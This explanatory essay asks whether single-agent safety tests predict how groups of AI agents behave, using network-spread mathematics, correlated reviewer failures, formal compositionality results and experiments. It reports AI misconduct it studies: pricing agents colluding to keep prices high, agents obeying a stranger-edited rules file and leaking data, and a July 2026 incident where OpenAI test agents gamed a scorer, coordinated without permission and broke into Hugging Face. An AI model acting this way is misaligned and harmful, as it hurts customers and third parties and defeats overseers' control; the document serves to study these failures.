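The mathematics comes from the study of epidemics. Newman derived the average outbreak size and the threshold for networks with any distribution of contacts in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*. In Newman's model, links run both ways and passing a disease back to its source has no effect, so the threshold for p = 0.2 is 6 contacts instead of 5. The exact figures depend on such details, but there is a threshold in either case.

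Even when a network's shape is known, an average score doesn't determine the chance of a large outbreak. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that this chance can change while the threshold and the final size stay the same. If each agent forwards the message to all 8 contacts in one run out of five and to nobody in the other four, the average is still 0.2 per contact, and a large outbreak would still reach 64 per cent of the network. But the probability q that the spread dies out now solves q = 0.8 + 0.2q^8, so the chance of a large outbreak drops from 70 per cent to about 14 per cent.

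Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of model to AI agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from a Tencent laboratory. They define R as the number of agents that one corrupted agent contacts before someone or something corrects it, multiplied by the probability that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour. Faster correction lowers R even if every agent's test score stays the same. They call R "a deployment parameter", which a one-step test cannot measure directly. An ordinary propensity test measures only whether an agent starts an unsafe plan, but they found agents much more likely to adopt another agent's unsafe plan than to start one.

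These models simplify a lot. Real agents do not choose contacts at random, and hearing the same claim from several others may make an agent more credulous or more suspicious. Experiments are needed to find out how errors spread in real groups.

The arithmetic also partly supports the view that single-agent evaluation can be enough. If a platform limits each agent to 3 contacts and p is at most 0.2, the expected total is at most 2.5 agents, whatever the shape of the network. If p is lower, the cap can be higher. A thousand clean test runs put p below about 0.3 per cent, which keeps R under 1 for up to about 330 contacts per agent, provided that the tests resemble real use. But testing agents does not limit their contacts, so the platform has to enforce the cap.

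### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose a company has three AI reviewers check every document, and an error gets through only if all three miss it. Each reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Three agents that each miss 10 per cent of errors would together miss about 10 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they miss the same errors, and up to 1,000 get through. The agents' individual scores are the same in both cases.

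Even without assuming that the reviewers miss errors independently, their individual miss rates limit how many errors can get through. The three can't all miss an error more often than the best reviewer does, so at most 10 per cent get through. The best reviewer alone would give the same bound, so the company can't claim any extra safety from the scores of the other two it paid for.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how far from independent such agents can be. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules to avoid errors from an AI judge. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap, but choosing one from another company did not reduce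 it further. Some of the overlap may come from errors the second agent inherited from the first, but the reduction from changing models suggests that shared weaknesses also contribute.

Shared weaknesses do not always make a group less safe. Suppose a job passes through a chain of three agents and succeeds only if all three do. If each agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the chain works 72.9 per cent of the time when their failures are independent and 90 per cent when they always fail together. Multiplying the scores assumes independence, so when failures overlap it underestimates the reliability of a chain and overestimates that of backups. The size of the error also varies. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which three agents that each succeed 61 per cent of the time decide by majority, and a plausible degree of overlap raises the failure rate only from about 34 to 37 per cent.

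The safest calculation, which assumes the worst about how agents' failures combine, is often useless in practice. If four agents in a chain are each right 75 per cent of the time, the whole chain might never work, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee from records of which agents succeed on the same tasks. In one four-agent data set, adding records for groups of three to those for pairs raised the guaranteed success rate for the same agents from about 25 to 41 per cent, because the evaluators knew more about how their failures coincided. Such a guarantee applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and topology covered by the data.

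### Accidents in which nothing fails

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) analyses events as different as the loss of an American military helicopter to friendly fire and the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. The blog essay *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the book's central claim: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Engineers who applied Leveson's method to the US ballistic missile defence system found that components that worked well individually had problems in combination.

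In remarks published by the trade magazine Control, Leveson observed that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", and blamed interactive complexity and tight coupling. The sociologist Charles Perrow had made both ideas well known in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. In a *tightly coupled* system, effects spread too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will occasionally have serious accidents however good their parts are, and that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. Leveson is more optimistic. She argues that engineers can identify the limits the whole system must stay within and build controls that enforce them, instead of relying mainly on backups.

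Tight coupling raises R in the corrupted-message example because it means many contacts and slow correction. The three reviewers illustrate Leveson's doubts about backups. But Leveson's remedy depends on someone being able to control the whole system, and nobody can do that when the agents belong to strangers.

The engineering literature also relies heavily on studies of accidents, which cannot show how often systems made of sound parts run safely. Commercial aircraft contain many separately certified components and rarely crash, but aviation authorities also certify the complete aircraft, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

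### Guarantees that carry over

Some properties of single agents carry over to any group. Suppose an agent never takes a certain harmful action, whatever messages, files or tool results it receives. If other agents can't alter its software, they can influence it only through those inputs, so no arrangement of agents can make it take the action. A group of such agents will never take it either. In the corrupted-message example, this corresponds to p = 0, which makes R zero regardless of the number of contacts.

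A test score is much weaker than such a guarantee, because it covers only the inputs that evaluators tried. Guarantees more often come from the software around a model. For example, a payment tool can block every transfer above €500, however persuasive the request.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) studies systems in which an agent needs a valid proof of authorisation before it can take a protected action. The guarantees hold only if every protected action goes through the check, the checker is trustworthy, different parties control their own credentials, and those who sign authorisations do so honestly. A compromised signer can approve a false claim that passes every check.

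Even a perfect guarantee prevents only harms that consist of a forbidden action, so permitted actions can still add up to harm. A thousand agents that share an account and obey the €500 limit could together withdraw €499,000 in transfers of €499. If a shared service can handle 10,000 requests a minute and each agent sends at most 20 a minute, up to 500 agents can use it safely, but 600 could overload it. Limiting each agent helps, but it caps total harm only if someone also limits the number of agents.

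Prices are even harder to govern with rules for individual agents. Charging €40 for a dinner is normal in a competitive town, but may be part of the harm in a town where every restaurant's pricing agent has learned not to undercut the others, so no list of forbidden actions could include "charge €40". To follow a rule against keeping prices too high, an agent would have to know what prices would have been under competition, which depends on everyone else. Common ownership doesn't remove the difficulty. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only agents that one organisation controls, and still lists cases where each agent pursues a reasonable objective and the collective result is poor.

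### What the formal results prove

Several papers from 2026 try to determine by proof whether a system made of safe agents is itself safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. For example, if one agent can read a customer database but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can email anyone but cannot read the database, they can leak the data only by working together.

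Let u₁ stand for reading the database, u₂ for sending email and f for leaking the data, which requires both. Spera writes cl(A) for everything that can be reached from a set of capabilities A. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The proof assumes that agents pool all their capabilities and never lose one, and it concerns what agents could do, whatever their inclinations. It also depends on the "requires both" rule. If every step needs only one prerequisite, anything the pair can reach, one of them could already reach alone. But steps with several prerequisites are common. Spera found them in 42.6 per cent of 900 records of AI systems using tools, though this figure does not measure how often such steps are dangerous.

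Spera also gives a test for whole groups, based on a list of the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a combination on that list. Checking a group against the list is quick, but making the list can take an impractical amount of computing in large systems. Somebody also has to know all the capabilities and dependencies beforehand.

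The proof allows for single-agent guarantees that still hold when agents are combined. If the email agent would never send customer data outside the company, whatever it received, the pair could not leak the data. A capability test might miss the danger because the email agent has no customer data to send when tested alone. But a stricter rule for the email agent would fix this case, so Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix the problem goes too far.

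In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove a positive result. A *shield* is software that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. In their simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. This is like two cars at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, where 1 means driving onto the bridge. If each shield has to allow for anything the other agent might do, both shields block 1, which is safe but keeps either car from crossing. If the second agent must always choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

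The researchers check such obligations as a set. Together they must imply the group's safety rule, and the agents must be able to meet them from the start. If both conditions hold, any combination of actions the shields allow is safe, and the agents need no central controller while they run. In one of the six test environments, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through, so the runner's safety depends on the other two staying on the plates. In three of the six, no set of shields could satisfy the chosen safety rule while guarding against every possible action by the other agents.

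Adalat and colleagues assume an accurate, finite model of the environment, agents with a common goal, and a shield on every agent. A company might come close to meeting these conditions in its own warehouse, but restaurant-booking assistants built by dozens of unrelated developers would not. Somebody also has to check the agents' obligations together, so the method still requires assessing the group, even if this is done on paper before any agent runs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also combines guarantees only where stated conditions hold at each step. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for instance, engineers can trace which contracts relied on the old one.

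Guarantees that hold only with some probability are harder to combine. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of protection for a single agent. They use the chain rule of probability, by which the chance that all three layers hold is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The second and third terms are conditional, so scores from separate tests of B and C cannot simply replace them. The paper lists the extension to several agents among the field's most important open problems.

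*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that alignment limits what each agent does while topology determines what the group does, and reports that results changed greatly when the same agents spoke in a different order. But usually both alignment and topology affect what the group does. In the network with 8 contacts, halving p to 0.1 lowers R to 0.8 and prevents large outbreaks without changing any connections. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* concludes that safety "cannot be inferred from communication topology alone", because models differ in what they do with the same message.

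*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) claims only that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to groups "by default", so designers may still be able to build groups that preserve it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) goes further and argues that a good structure can produce reliable results from unreliable agents, for instance by giving the agents that check work different information from the agents that produce it.

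*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the most sweeping version of the claim, that "Alignment does not compose". But it concedes that none of the studies it cites for this point showed that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of the harm in those studies may therefore come from flaws in individual agents that a better single-agent test would have caught.

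## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Formal arguments can establish that a group of safe agents might cause harm, but only experiments can show how agents built on language models behave together. In a good experiment, researchers measure an agent by itself, then put it into a group and measure the group. If a sensible evaluator would have expected the group result from the solo result, single-agent evaluation was enough in that case. Some of the best-known studies measure only the group, so it is hard to tell whether the group caused a failure or just gave a flawed agent more opportunity to fail.

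### Teams that share a task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on a large scale. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and crafting objects in Minecraft. Each model worked in five setups: alone and in four kinds of team. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task set and setup, with 20 to 100 tasks in each. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so it could not do better just by doing more work.

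The designs differ in which agents communicate with each other. In an independent team, several agents work separately and a program combines their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents message one another.

| Design | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to a lone agent |
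|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column, calculated from the first, is the team's share of failed tasks divided by the lone agent's. Kim and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, which is somewhat higher than their averages imply for three of the four designs.

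The figure of 17.2 is for trace-level amplification, an estimate of the extra work that poor coordination creates. Kim and colleagues calculated it from the text the agents produced while working. It does not mean that teams failed 17 times as often as lone agents, which would be impossible because lone agents failed 53 per cent of the tasks. Teams of independent agents did badly because nothing in their design caught mistakes. One agent's mistake could not mislead another, because these agents exchange no messages.

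The three designs in which agents reviewed one another's work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7 per cent compared with a lone agent, and by 31.4 per cent in financial analysis, where a reviewer can verify the numbers. This is good evidence that groups don't always make errors worse. But these teams completed only about as many tasks as a lone agent. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a lone agent, so coordination used up much of the shared budget.

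The score of an agent working alone partly predicted the group's result. When a lone agent completed more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, adding agents usually made results worse. This rule held for 15 of 16 pairs of model and task set in software repair and command-line work, but it does little to predict how large the change will be or which design will cause it. Lone agents had similar average scores in financial analysis and command-line work, but a coordinator raised the average from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent in financial analysis and lowered it from 34.4 to 27.8 per cent in command-line work. Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model that combines the lone agent's score with measures of coordination. It explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in results not used to build it, although it identified the best design 87 per cent of the time. *Decomposition Buys Integrity,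 Not Yield* (2026) objects that the model does not separate the size of a task from the design of the team.

All these scores measure competence. Failing at a Minecraft recipe harms nobody, so the study is relevant to safety mainly where people rely on the agents' answers.

A coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows mistakes through teams with different shapes, including a star, in which everyone talks to one central agent, and a mesh, in which members talk to one another directly. In its model, a mistake spreads at first if

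β × ρ(A) > δ.

Here β measures how readily an agent adopts a neighbour's error, δ is the rate at which affected agents recover, and ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, measures how densely the agents are connected. With five agents and two-way links, ρ(A) is 2 for a star and 4 for a full mesh, so the mesh needs twice the recovery rate to contain the same error. But the star did not contain the error in the experiment, where the best-fitting δ was zero and the error reached every agent.

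The two studies are compatible because Kim and colleagues' coordinator reviewed the work it received, while a central agent that only passes messages on will spread them to the whole team faster than any other agent could. An evaluator could estimate β with a single agent by sending it messages that contain errors and counting how often it repeats them, but that would not show how far an error will travel, as in the corrupted-message example. According to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, studies of topology have found that moderately sparse links work best, because they slow errors but still let useful information through.

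### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

Unlike the members of these teams, competing sellers do not work towards the same result, but high prices can benefit them all at their customers' expense. In 2024, Fish and colleagues gave language-model agents the job of setting prices in a simulated market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which reviews that work, uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without being designed to collude. Simpler learning algorithms had produced similar results, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Fish and colleagues found that language models started keeping prices high sooner. Rewording the instructions changed how high prices went but did not bring them down to the competitive level.

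Researchers have since studied when this happens and when it breaks down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between one agent and several, using a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As the only seller in a market, the model followed its instructions and learned to charge within 1 per cent of the most profitable price without knowing how demand worked.

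Keppo and colleagues then had two copies compete for up to 1,000 rounds. In each round, each agent saw its own recent prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could not send messages. In all ten runs, the two copies settled on nearly the same price, averaging $1.80. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. When the agents were told to maximise only immediate profit, prices settled at $1.47.

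Standard economics can explain the difference. Suppose each of two sellers earns €100 a day while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts its rival earns €150 for one day, after which both cut prices and earn €70 a day from then on. Let d be the value a seller places on tomorrow's profit as a fraction of today's. Keeping the price high pays if

d ≥ (150 − 100) / (150 − 70) = 0.625.

A seller that ignores the future has d = 0 and will undercut. Keppo and colleagues told their patient agents to use d = 0.95. The threshold rises if a rival detects an undercut only some of the time, because a seller can expect to get away with cheating for a while. With a 30 per cent chance of detection each day, the threshold is 50 / (50 + 0.3 × 30), or about 0.85. The model wrote about avoiding "a ruinous price war", which fits this account, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of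 how it reaches its answer.

Differences between the sellers weakened the effect, as the theory predicts. Prices ended 10 per cent above the competitive level when a patient agent faced an impatient one, and 7 per cent above it when only one agent could see its rival's past prices. Against a simpler learning algorithm, the language model never settled on a stable price, and prices ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Prices reached 21 per cent above the competitive level, with the larger version leading and the smaller one following.

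Prices also fell as sellers were added. Three patient copies settled at $2.00 and four at $1.63. Five copies never settled, and the lowest price among them after 1,000 rounds averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level and conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. But they measure every case against the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, and that price should fall as more sellers join. Their demand formula and settings give a competitive price of about $1.37 for three sellers and $1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, three sellers charged about 46 per cent too much and five about 15 per cent. Adding sellers still reduced overpricing, but by less than the published percentages suggest.

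The same model charged anywhere from $1.47 to $2.00 depending on its instructions, the information available to it and who else was selling, a range that testing it alone could not have revealed.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show that the software around a language model strongly affects the prices it sets. In their most competitive market, two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer, so theory predicts prices close to cost. They tested language models in this market with two setups. In the first, the agent set a price every round after seeing the full record, including its rival's prices. In the second, the agent worked from a summary of its own results and updated its plan, a set of probabilities for different prices, only every 25 or 50 rounds. Two agents with the first setup kept prices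 high, while two with the second brought them down almost to the minimum.

The two set-ups also used different prompts, and those for the first included language about pursuing profit from earlier pricing experiments. To find out which features affected prices, Bichler and colleagues started from the first set-up and changed one feature at a time. They ran each version five times, in a less competitive market where the sellers' goods differ. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices most. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. The runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the model will miss choices that help determine the price.

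One of their side experiments suggests a better single-agent test. They paired an agent of the first kind with a simple program that raised its price one step whenever it made a sale and lowered it one step whenever it didn't. By the third round, the agent was matching the program's price exactly. Because both then made sales, the program kept raising its price and the agent followed, until both reached the maximum in round 21. This was a single run, but it shows that an evaluator can observe the tendency with one language model and a scripted rival. The choice of rival matters, because an agent of the same kind gave up its high price after about 200 rounds against a more sophisticated algorithm that kept undercutting it slightly.

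### Users of a common resource

Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents that each take 10 tonnes a month can fish forever. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tonnes and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 they take each month.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues turned this old problem into a test for language models called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Agents that share a lake take turns fishing and talking, and a run ends after 12 simulated months or when the fish run out. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarizes the finding that only a small fraction of models kept the resource going and that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of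 taking too much.

That explanation supports single-agent testing. An evaluator could give one agent the whole lake and see whether it works out that 50 tonnes is the limit. If it takes 60, the mistake has nothing to do with other agents. If it passes but then overfishes in a group of five, the cause must be its incentives or what it expects the others to do. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also reports later work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved the resource better than short-sighted ones.

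According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), experiments on public goods and coordination have found that stronger reasoning does not reliably make models cooperate, and that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by doing so. The paper argues that cooperation is not a stable property of a model, so evaluators should specify the environment in which agents interact.

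*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents sharing a fishery propose rules and vote on them, and software enforced whatever passed. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups in which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. So making rules helped the agents avoid waste but did not help them share out an unavoidable loss.

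A single-agent test can't produce this result, because voting requires more than one agent. The result is encouraging for people who want to govern shared environments, since changing the rules improved the outcome without changing the model. The limit is just as important to them, because rules that look effective in good conditions may fail when they are most needed, during a shortage.

### Agents in a simulated market and on a chat server

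For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a market where AI assistants act for customers and AI service agents act for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. An assistant might receive a request for empanadas and free parking, search for suitable restaurants, question their agents, receive offers and pay for one. The customers and restaurants are all invented.

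This experiment compared the agents' results with the best possible outcome for customers, not with the results of a lone agent. Leading models came close to that outcome only when the search tool returned ideal results, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer.

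The preference for first offers is a flaw in the individual assistant, and an evaluator could find it by showing one assistant the same offers in different orders. The effect on the market is harder to see from that test. If customers' assistants reward speed, restaurants have a reason to invest in quick replies instead of better food, and any restaurant that refuses will lose business.

The most realistic of these studies, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), was also the least controlled. It aimed to establish that failures can happen, not to count how often. The team ran six agents for two weeks, four on one chat server and two on another. The agents had their own email accounts, files and command lines. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The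 paper reports eleven case studies, with no failure rates and no comparison with agents working alone.

At least seven of the eleven cases involve only one agent and the people writing to it. One agent refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. A researcher persuaded an agent to delete its own files by taking the owner's display name and opening a new private chat. These are ordinary mistakes about whom to trust, and single-agent tests with realistic tools and several users could have found them.

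In other cases, a group made an individual mistake worse. A researcher persuaded one agent to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, then added invented "holidays" with harmful instructions. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down and, unprompted, sent one of them the link. Testing the agent alone could have revealed that it would obey a file a stranger controlled, but not how many agents would end up with the link.

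A few of the failures required a multi-agent setting. One agent read its own messages in a shared channel, mistook them for those of a second copy of itself, and began to publish its source code so that the two could compare. In another case, an email told two agents that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. Both correctly refused to follow the email's instructions. But they confirmed their decision by asking the account that might have been stolen, and each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence. Because both agents relied on the same flawed check, having two of them offered less protection than it seemed to.

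Interaction between agents also improved one agent's behavior. When a researcher asked two agents separately to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The two later discussed the request without any prompting from the researchers. The agent that had refused warned that the request looked like a manipulation attempt, and the other agreed to stop following such requests. A test of the second agent alone would have recorded its initial failure but not the later correction. Another agent refused repeated attempts to make it broadcast a malicious message to others.

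### Leading instructions and few runs

Many of these experiments encourage the behaviour they study. Keppo and colleagues told agents to value future profit highly and reminded them of their previous pricing plans. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, two agents talked for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), but a researcher had told each to answer the other's messages and add a follow-up question. Such results show what agents can do under plausible instructions, but not how often they do it outside experiments designed to look for it. A company might never give its agents those instructions.

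The experiments also use few runs. Two patient sellers settled on a high price in ten runs out of ten. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, the true rate could still be as low as about 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With five out of five, it could be as low as about 55 per cent. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another study of the shared fishery, also uses five runs for each combination of model, relationship and topology. One reason for using so few is that runs can take a long time, as a full 1,000-round pricing game took Keppo and colleagues two to three days of computing.

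Almost all the settings are artificial as well. The pricing agents could not lose customers through bad publicity or be penalized by a competition authority. The fishing agents could not switch to another lake. Real institutions and stakes might prevent some of these harms or lead to others.

### Whether more capable agents do better

Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were ones such as GPT-5, although they also found consistent preferences among the designs in frontier models outside that comparison. One of the fishery studies used GPT-4.1 and open models such as Meta's Llama 3.3. Whether the findings still hold depends on which kinds of failure become less common as models become more capable.

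More capable models scored higher in every design Kim and colleagues tried, which fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will ease as agents improve. Keppo and colleagues found no similar improvement among AI sellers. When they repeated their main pricing experiments with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model than their original one, they got broadly the same results. Prices above the competitive level also did not indicate a weak model, since the original model priced almost perfectly when it was the only seller.

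One hopeful result is that GPT-5-mini also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. An auditor can check whether a seller has included such an instruction, and a single-agent test can measure whether the agent follows it. But a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to include one unless someone else requires it.

### What better single-agent tests could have caught

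Many group failures would have shown up in a more realistic test of a single agent, but others could be seen only when the other agents or their shared rules were present.

| Group result | Could a better test of one agent have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Agents leaked private emails and obeyed impostors (Shapira and colleagues) | Yes, with realistic tools and several users |
| Assistants favoured the first offer (Bansal and colleagues) | Yes, by changing the order of the offers |
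| Models took too many fish because they misjudged the future (*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*) | Yes, by giving one agent the whole lake |
| An error reached the whole team (*From Spark to Fire*) | In part: the chance of repeating an error, but not its reach |
| Teams did better or worse than a lone agent (Kim and colleagues) | In part: the solo score often gave the direction, but not the size |
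| Sellers kept prices high (Keppo and colleagues; Bichler and colleagues) | In part: a scripted rival can reveal the tendency, but not the price in a given market |
| Two agents took each other's agreement as proof (Shapira and colleagues) | No, though a test could have found that each trusted the wrong account |
| Self-government helped in abundance but not in scarcity (*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*) | No |

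The first three rows support the view that better agents make better groups. They also show that the usual test of a single agent is too simple, because a model answering one honest user's questions never has to deal with an impostor or many competing offers.

For the cases in the middle rows of the table, a solo test supplies one number in a calculation that also requires facts about the group. A company that runs all the agents can find these out. In what Reid and colleagues call an open setting, a seller's evaluator could test the agent against a dozen scripted rivals and still not know which rivals it will meet or what they will be able to see.

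Dangerous combinations of abilities raise a similar problem. In 2024, Jones and colleagues showed that someone can use several models together to cause harm even when each model is safe by itself. Spera's proof has since given a general account of how such combinations arise. The attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 relied on a related tactic, though with a single company's model. Testing one model can measure what it contributes to such an attack, but to judge the danger, the evaluator also has to know what the other models can do and whether anyone can see every part of the attack.

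## The July 2026 OpenAI incident as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but hundreds of them found one another and carried out the intrusion together, with no human directing them. Unlike the experiments on pricing and fishing, this case had a real victim and was not designed to have agents act as a group.

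### A test meant for agents working alone

ExploitGym is a capability test in which each agent must use a known security flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its customers' versions and let some agents work for days. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a computer environment cut off from everything else). According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things.

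Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as the average other task.

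### How the group formed

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help by leaving a note in a service that all the agents shared. Other agents found the note and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the first note, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became a manager. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the channel while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the manager. Agents claimed ownership of jobs, called for holds and vetoes to avoid disrupting one another, and set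 up mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordination still failed at times. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and another complained that somebody had overwritten shared work even though it had asked for a hold.

The agents spent most of their effort on cheating. They worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flags were found, so the attack gained them nothing.

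The safeguards meant to confine the agents failed, and on 11 July the intrusion became the group's main activity. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack began. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests a week later.

### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing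 important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some editing decisions.

Wijk and colleagues had nearly complete records. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. The records were harder to interpret, because there were about 1,300 transcripts and many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", as reported in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The AI readers made mistakes, and the researchers warn that these readers may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated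 the agents in the incident were. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the judgements about skill and motive.

The two reports are also less independent than they look. OpenAI supplied the data for both and drew on the outside team's work in its own report. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

### The case that the fault lay in each agent

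OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. An evaluator could test for most of these with a single agent. They could give it an impossible task and count how often it stops and reports the problem, or leave a note, apparently from a stranger, where the agent will find it and count how often it replies. Testing whether the agent adopts other agents' goals requires only a scripted peer, much as one scripted rival was enough to show that a pricing agent would follow prices upwards.

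There is good evidence that agents misbehaved without encouragement from other agents. On 8 May, before the first known message between agents, one agent in training was stuck on a spreadsheet task because it couldn't reach the files it needed, so it tried to break into the shared service to get them. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

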